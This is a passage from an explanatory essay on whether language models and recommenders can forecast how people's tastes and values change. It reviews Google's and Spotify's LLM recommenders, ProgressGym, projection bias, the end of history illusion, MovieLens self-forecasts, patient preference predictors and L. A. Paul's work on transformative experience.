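The researchers also asked the language model to write a separate summary of recent viewing that focused on shifts in genre and tone. Combining it with the long-term summary did not clearly improve predictions for users who watched only new titles. For those users, describing a change that had already begun did little to help predict what they would choose next.

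### Forecasting the views of whole populations

Some researchers forecast groups instead of individuals. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) trains language models to predict how people of a given country, age, gender, education and income will answer a survey question, given the group's answers in the previous round of the survey. This may be easier than forecasting one person, because individual changes can cancel out. If a tenth of a group switches from yes to no and another tenth switches from no to yes, the share answering yes stays the same, although a fifth of the group changed their minds.

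*ProgressGym* (2024) applies this approach to moral views over centuries. It warns that AI systems trained on today's values could help entrench today's moral mistakes, much as a system trained in an earlier century might have defended practices that people now condemn. It provides nine centuries of historical text, 18 language models based on it, and three challenges for algorithms: following values as they change, predicting changes before they happen, and managing the feedback that arises when people and AI systems influence each other's values.

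The prediction challenge requires a real forecast, and the project offers algorithms that extrapolate past changes as a starting point. But a population's values can change without any individual changing their mind, because older generations die and younger ones replace them. So even an accurate forecast of what most people will believe in 2100 would be little help in predicting what a particular person alive today will come to believe. Nine centuries also provide only one course of history to learn from, recorded by the minority who could write. And extrapolating a trend doesn't show whether the trend is progress.

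### Google's search for new interests

Companies already use language models to suggest interests outside people's habits. *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Google tested on a short-video platform with billions of users, presumably YouTube. The system sorts videos into 761 groups by topic. A language model, Gemini Pro, receives two topics a user has recently watched and suggests a new one. In the paper's example, it suggests sharks and other sea life for someone who has watched videos about buses and tropical fruit. An ordinary recommender then chooses videos on that topic.

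Running a language model for every visit would be too slow and expensive, so Google computed a suggestion for each of the 579,121 possible pairs of topics in advance. Everyone with the same pair gets the same suggested topic, regardless of what other information the system might have about them.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Pro on 7,610 examples of users who had taken up a new topic. As training continued, the model's predictions on new examples improved and then worsened, and they were always much less accurate than its predictions on the training examples. The researchers take this as a sign that the model was relying on its general knowledge instead of memorising past examples, but it could equally mean that people's next interests are hard to predict. The examples also came from the platform's own logs, so some of them reflect what its older recommenders showed users.

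In live tests, the system recommended more unfamiliar topics than Google's existing methods, and users responded to them about as well as to recommendations based on their known tastes. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) added a second Gemini model, trained on users' reactions, to improve the suggestions.

By June 2026, Google had a version that writes a profile of each user. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Gemini Nano, to list a user's existing interests and suggest related new ones. In a live test of more than 30 days, the number of topics people engaged with rose by 0.04 per cent. The test group also had 0.03 per cent more users with several "lasting" topics than the ordinary group, or about three more for every 10,000. Wang and colleagues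 conclude that the system turns chance discoveries into long-term interests, but they don't define "lasting", and a test of little more than a month can't show that an interest lasts for years.

The paper also reports that people were 13.6 per cent more likely to watch a video they were shown if it came from the suggested new interests rather than their existing ones. This comparison probably makes the new interests look better than they were. Another part of the recommender decides which candidates to show, and it showed videos from the new interests 40.91 per cent less often. If it chose only the most promising of them, those videos would do well even if the average suggestion was poor.

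### Spotify's podcast discoveries

*Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (D'Amico, De Nadai and colleagues, 2026) describes GLIDE, Spotify's podcast recommender, which is built on Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta. Each episode has a four-part code derived from its title and description, and the model learns to generate these codes as if they were words. Similar episodes tend to have similar codes, so the model can recommend an episode that nobody has played. The model receives the listener's recent history, a compressed record of her long-term tastes, and an instruction to pick either a show she has tried before or one she hasn't.

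In a 21-day randomised test, adding GLIDE's suggestions to listeners' home screens increased plays from shows outside their habits by 5.4 per cent and plays from shows new to them by 14.3 per cent. Spotify publicised the system again in August 2026 (Salvador, 2026, *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*).

This is good evidence that GLIDE changed what people played, but it doesn't show that GLIDE forecast a change in anyone's taste. Spotify counts a show as outside a listener's habits if she has played less than ten minutes of it in the past 28 days, so the 5.4 per cent includes returns to old favourites. A show that is new to her may also suit a taste she has had for years, as when a lifelong jazz fan finds another jazz podcast.

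Plays of new shows also depend on how many new shows appear on the screen. Suppose a service suggests 100 unfamiliar shows and people play 2 per cent of them. If it suggests 115 and people still play 2 per cent, plays of new shows rise by 15 per cent, though the choices are no better. To test whether GLIDE chooses better shows, Spotify could show both groups the same number of unfamiliar shows and let GLIDE choose them for only one group.

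A longer test would help separate brief curiosity from lasting interest. Salvador reports that Spotify's researchers have worked on predicting whether a listener will keep playing a newly discovered podcast over the next two months. Even if the listener does, they might never have come to like the show without the recommendation.

A company could test forecasting by having the language model predict an interest that each user will develop within a year, and keeping the prediction secret. It would then suggest that interest to a random half of the users. If the other half took it up more often than a frozen tracker of their old tastes predicted, the model would have forecast a change that it did not cause. The difference between the two halves would show the suggestion's effect. The predictions would have to be about a future year, or come from a model whose training text ends before the year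 begins, because text from 2026 may reveal which podcasts became popular in 2025.

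## Do models foresee people's future wants better than people do?

A model's forecast of someone's tastes can be compared with the person's own forecast as well as with the persistence baseline. Our listener knows things that no log contains, such as who her new friends are and whether she has begun to find pop dull. If she could accurately predict what she will want in two years, a service could ask her. Psychologists and economists have tested how well people make such forecasts, and much of their evidence suggests that people underestimate how much they will change.

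### Too close to today

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far. They call this error projection bias and describe it as a weighted average:

predicted future taste = (1 − α) × true future taste + α × present taste

An α of 0 means a perfect forecast, and an α of 1 means the person expects to want exactly what she wants now, which is the persistence baseline. The jazz album from earlier scores 0.18 for our listener today and will score 0.82 in two years. With α at 0.4, she would predict 0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.56.

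An experiment on office workers gives a rough idea of α. The workers chose a snack that they would receive a week later, either late in the afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry, or just after lunch. They also made the choice at one of those two times. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack:

| | Will be hungry | Will be full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry now | 78% | 42% |
| Full now | 56% | 26% |

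Loewenstein and colleagues measure true tastes by the choices of workers whose hunger would be the same on both days, which gives 78 per cent when hungry and 26 per cent when full. The percentage for hungry workers choosing for a time when they would be full should then have been 52 points lower. It was 36 points lower, which makes α about 0.3. The percentage for full workers choosing for a time when they would be hungry was only 30 points higher, which makes α about 0.4.

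Someone with this bias still forecasts fairly well. With α at 0.4, our listener's prediction for the jazz album is off by 0.26, compared with 0.64 for the persistence baseline. A person with any α below 1 beats that baseline, while some of the models described earlier do not.

However, the formula assumes that people know which way their tastes will change. People can easily foresee that they will be hungry again by late afternoon, but slower changes are harder to predict. Kahneman and Snell (1992), in *Predicting a changing taste*, asked people to predict how their liking for plain yogurt and short pieces of music would change over a week of daily exposure. The most common prediction was that liking would fall, even where it rose. The changes individuals predicted had little or no correlation with the changes they experienced. Because tastes were also fairly stable overall, someone could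 have predicted quite accurately how much she would like the yogurt at the end of the week without knowing whether she would like it more or less than before.

### Ten years back and ten years ahead

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, studied forecasts over a much longer period. In one study, 7,130 adults named their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday. A random half said whether each had been the same ten years earlier, and the rest predicted whether each would be the same ten years later. The researchers compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the reports of 40-year-olds, so that both covered the same decade of life.

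People predicted fewer changes over the next decade than people ten years older reported over the last one, and even the oldest group showed this gap. Quoidbach and colleagues call this the end of history illusion, because people seem to believe they have just finished changing. Their studies covered more than 19,000 people, most of whom joined through the website of a French television programme about happiness.

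The illusion may also cost people money. In a separate study of 170 people, one group would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years' time. The other group would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform in the coming week. Part of this gap could instead arise because a band that was at its best ten years ago may now be worse.

Critics doubted that the main comparison measures a forecasting error. Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion*, objected that it relies on people's memories of themselves instead of data on actual change. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, their predictions of future change could be accurate and still look too low.

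For personality, the original paper does include some data on actual change, from 3,808 Americans who took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where 1 means no change, the Americans' two tests scored 0.52. The French participants' present personalities scored 0.51 against the ones they remembered and 0.65 against the ones they predicted. People seem to have remembered change accurately but predicted too little of it.

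Noise could explain this gap too. The Americans answered on two separate occasions, so ordinary variation in their answers lowered the agreement between them, whereas the French participants described both selves in one sitting. If two tests taken in the same week would agree at 0.8, dividing 0.52 by 0.8 gives 0.65, exactly the stability people predicted. In that case, the predictions were right and the remembered changes were exaggerated. The paper has no comparable check for music, food or hobbies.

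The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised another objection, which Berreby describes on the website Big Think. Suppose each of the five favourites has a 30 per cent chance of changing within ten years. The best prediction for each one is that it will stay the same, so a perfectly informed person with no bias would predict no changes, even though people ten years older would report an average of 1.5.

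The paper's supplement partly supports this objection. Participants answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which the researchers later reduced to two categories. Quoidbach and colleagues report a standardised effect of 0.19 with two categories and 0.06 with the original four. Much, though not all, of the headline result for preferences therefore seems to come from the two-category scoring. However, the objection doesn't apply to a follow-up in which 1,163 people said how much they had changed "as a person" or expected to change. There too, people expected less change than older people reported.

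### Forecasts of phone use

Records of behaviour don't depend on people's memory. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their phones that measured how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A random group could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from this use over three weeks. The researchers asked participants to predict their use and compared the predictions with the app's records.

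During those three weeks, the payment reduced use by 56 minutes a day, close to the 52 minutes participants had predicted. Use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, which is evidence of habit, or state dependence. Participants' predictions of this lasting effect were also close and, if anything, slightly too large.

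This forecast is impressive because it concerns the effect of an intervention that most of them had probably never experienced. A model trained only on their earlier phone logs would have had no examples of payments to learn from.

People did slightly worse in ordinary conditions, without the payment or any other help. They underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 per cent, even though their use was fairly steady and the researchers had just reminded them of it. Predicting the same use as in the last period would have removed most of this bias.

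Participants also barely acted on what they knew. They learned about the payment three weeks in advance, and anyone planning around the habit would have cut down early to make the later cuts easier. They cut only about 5 minutes a day in advance, 12 per cent of what the researchers' model predicts for people who take full account of the habit. Allcott and colleagues conclude that people can be aware of a habit and still behave as if they weren't paying attention to it. A service that studied only their behaviour would wrongly infer that they hadn't foreseen the habit.

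Accurately predicting phone use also does not necessarily mean predicting what people want. The study estimates that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of the use it measured. Its longest predictions were made only weeks ahead, and few people acquire a new taste that quickly.

### Asking a stranger

People usually predict how they will feel about something by imagining it. They tend to picture the wrong details and to expect their feelings to last longer than they do. Someone who has already had the experience doesn't need to imagine it, so her report may be a better guide.

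National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes two experiments that the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues ran in 2009. In the first, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's profile and photograph, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. Before the date, each woman received the information she had not yet seen, so all of them knew the same things. Predictions based on the other woman's report had about half the error of those based on the profile and photograph.

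In the second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel about a judgement of their personality, which turned out to be unflattering for all of them. Those who knew only how another student had felt about such a judgement made errors 63 per cent smaller than those who had read descriptions of the possible results. Yet 75 per cent of the women in the first experiment thought the profile would have helped them more.

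The speed-dating experiment involved only about 30 women, and a profile reveals little about how a five-minute conversation will go. Both experiments also concerned immediate reactions. They show that when people have little information, one stranger's experience can predict their reactions better than their own imagination can.

Psychologists use the term "surrogation" for using another person's reaction to predict one's own. Collaborative filtering methods use the same logic to predict one user's reactions from those of other users. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes collaborative filtering as surrogation at scale.

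A made-up example shows when other people's reports should win. Suppose reactions to a concert differ for two reasons. Personal taste contributes a variance of 1, and the occasion, such as a listener's mood or her seat, contributes another 1 that nobody can predict. The expected squared errors are:

| Basis of the forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|
| One stranger's report | 4.0 |
| Average of 100 strangers' reports | 2.0 |
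| Average of 100 people who share half of her personal taste | 1.5 |
| Her own imagination, if its errors have a variance of 4 | 5.0 |
| Her own imagination, if its errors have a variance of 0.25 | 1.25 |

One stranger's reaction predicts what a person will enjoy better than poor imagination does, and the reactions of many similar people predict it much better than one stranger's. But someone who knows a band well can predict their own enjoyment better than any of these. Gilbert accepts that surrogation, which uses one person's reaction to predict another's, works badly where reactions vary widely, according to Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy*. He thinks such cases are rare, and expects that two randomly chosen people would rank all possible human experiences in almost the same order. People may agree that closely about warmth and hunger, but they differ much more about pop and jazz,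 so recommenders look for users with similar tastes.

### Filmgoers against four recommenders

Recommenders are good at predicting what people will like. *Making sense of recommendations*, by Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, found that recommenders predicted which jokes a person would find funny better than strangers, friends or family did, but the comparison did not include people predicting their own tastes.

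Chen and colleagues compared recommenders with people's forecasts of their own reactions. From March 2023 to May 2024, the film site MovieLens asked members how they expected to rate films they said they hadn't seen. In 551 cases, involving 277 members, the member rated the film at least a day later. The median gap was 58 days. The researchers compared these guesses with the site's own predictions and with three recommenders that they trained on up to 33 million ratings, including each member's latest ones:

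| Forecast | Correlation with later rating | Average error in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combination of all machine forecasts | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Ratings of similar films | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens's own prediction | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

Members predicted their own ratings more accurately than any of the models did. In predicting which of two films a member would prefer, their lead over the three trained recommenders was small enough to be due to chance. Adding members' guesses to all the data the models used cut the squared error by 26 per cent, so members had information that the ratings lacked. For instance, they might have disliked the trailer, or loved another film by the same director without rating it.

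The recommenders did best where they had the most data. In 238 further cases, members said they hadn't seen a film that they had rated earlier, typically about four years before. These were mostly old, popular films, and the members were heavy users of the site. The members' guesses had a correlation of 0.67 with their old ratings, compared with 0.69 to 0.73 for the recommenders' predictions.

The guesses also lost part of their advantage over time. Among films that members rated at least 90 days after guessing, the guesses still had a higher correlation than matrix factorisation, 0.59 against 0.50. But they put only 56 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 66 per cent for matrix factorisation and 73 per cent for the method based on similar films. This comparison includes only 27 members.

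The comparison has other limits. Members left 98.8 per cent of the prompts unanswered, and they were far more likely to watch and rate films they expected to love. Correcting for this selection as far as the data allowed didn't remove their lead. Making a guess might also have influenced the later rating, much as seeing a predicted rating does. But the correlation would then probably have faded faster than it did. The recommenders were also standard designs, and none was a recent sequence model or a language model.

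More importantly, the contest barely tests forecasts of changing taste. When members rated the same film twice, typically three years apart, their two ratings had a correlation of 0.86, so people's opinions of particular films don't change much. A member who predicts in May that she will enjoy a thriller in July mainly needs to know what she likes in May. The results suggest that people know their present tastes better than a recommender does, at least for a film they have heard something about.

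The guesses in this contest were made at most 419 days before the ratings they predicted. No published study seems to have compared people's and models' forecasts of the same tastes over a longer period, such as five or ten years.

If people's errors are as regular as the projection bias formula implies, the best forecaster might be a model that corrects people's own predictions. Our listener predicts that the album will score 0.56. A service that knew her α was 0.4 could subtract 0.4 × 0.18 and divide by 0.6, which recovers the true 0.82. But the division would increase any other error in her prediction by two-thirds, and the correction would fail completely if she had the direction of the change wrong, as the yogurt eaters did.

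### Predicting what patients would want

Doctors face a version of this problem when a patient is too ill to say which treatment she wants. A relative usually decides, based on what the patient would have chosen. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014 that a statistical model, which they called a patient preference predictor, could help by estimating the choice from the patient's age, sex and other characteristics.

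People do not predict each other's medical choices very accurately. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled earlier studies and found that relatives and other representatives predicted patients' choices correctly 68 per cent of the time. Smucker and colleagues (2000) found that assuming each elderly patient would make the most common choice was about as accurate. More recent proposals, similar to the digital twin, would train a language model on the patient's own writing.

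Patients can also forecast for themselves by writing down in advance what they would want, but this works only if their preferences last. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma et al., 2014) reviewed 24 studies with usable figures. In 17 of them, more than 70 per cent of preferences stayed the same over time. Preferences were more stable among people who were already seriously ill than among older people who weren't.

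One possible reason is that healthy people misjudge life with an illness. In a study that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, people without kidney disease rated life on long-term dialysis at 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rated it at 0.56. A second study followed people waiting for a kidney transplant. A year later, those who hadn't received one reported a better quality of life than they had predicted, while transplant recipients reported a worse one.

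A predictor trained on healthy people's answers about illnesses they only imagine having will learn their mistakes about how they would feel. Training it on answers from patients who have the illness uses surrogation, which means predicting how a person will feel from the reports of people already in that situation. Yet the usual accuracy tests would favour the first kind of predictor, because they compare its output with a person's present answers to hypothetical questions and can't compare it with what an unconscious patient would say now.

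### Having a child

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't forecast what they will want after some experiences. One of her main examples is having a first child. A woman who has never had a child can't know what it will be like, so she can't judge by imagination how much she would value it. Parenthood may also change what she cares about most, so she may no longer have the preferences on which she based her decision.

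Without having to imagine anything, a model can predict that a new mother will go to fewer concerts and care less about her career if that is what happened to similar women. *Transformative Treatments* (2018), by Paul and the sociologist Kieran Healy, challenges this use of other people's experience.

An average effect, like an average satiation curve, doesn't show how a given person will change. If having a child raises life satisfaction by an average of one point on a ten-point scale, every parent may gain one point, or 60 per cent may gain five points and 40 per cent may lose five.

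More fundamentally, Paul and Healy argue that a transformative experience changes the standard by which people judge the result. If a woman's satisfaction rises from 8 to 9 after she has a child, she may have got more of what she always wanted, or she may now want different things and have a life that she might have rated only 3 by her former preferences. The figures are the same either way, so even a perfect experiment that measured only satisfaction couldn't distinguish the two cases. Judging a recommender by the tastes it has created raises the same difficulty.

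One reply is that every forecast about an individual, even of whether she will play a certain song, comes from averages over people like her. Better data can narrow the group, for example to women of her age who were equally unsure about having children. The result is still a probability, but a 70 per cent chance is useful to know. Parenthood is an unusually hard case because most parents chose it, so their reports may not apply to someone who doesn't want a child. Luck in fertility treatment comes close to a random experiment, but only among people who want a child.

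The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues in reply that a person can make the decision by treating her future values as another uncertainty and using other people's experience to assign probabilities to them. Suppose that, on that evidence, a woman has a 70 per cent chance of valuing life as a parent at 9 and a 30 per cent chance of valuing it at 2. The expected value of parenthood is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9. If she values life without children at 6, and always would, parenthood has the higher expected value.

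That calculation uses only her future values, and her present self may value life as a parent at just 3. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes giving weight to a person's values at different times. In this example, having a child is the better option only if her future self receives more than 77 per cent of the weight. Paul also worries that a woman who trusts statistics about other people over her own sense of her future is no longer choosing authentically. A model could improve the estimate of 70 per cent, but it can't determine how much weight her future self should have.
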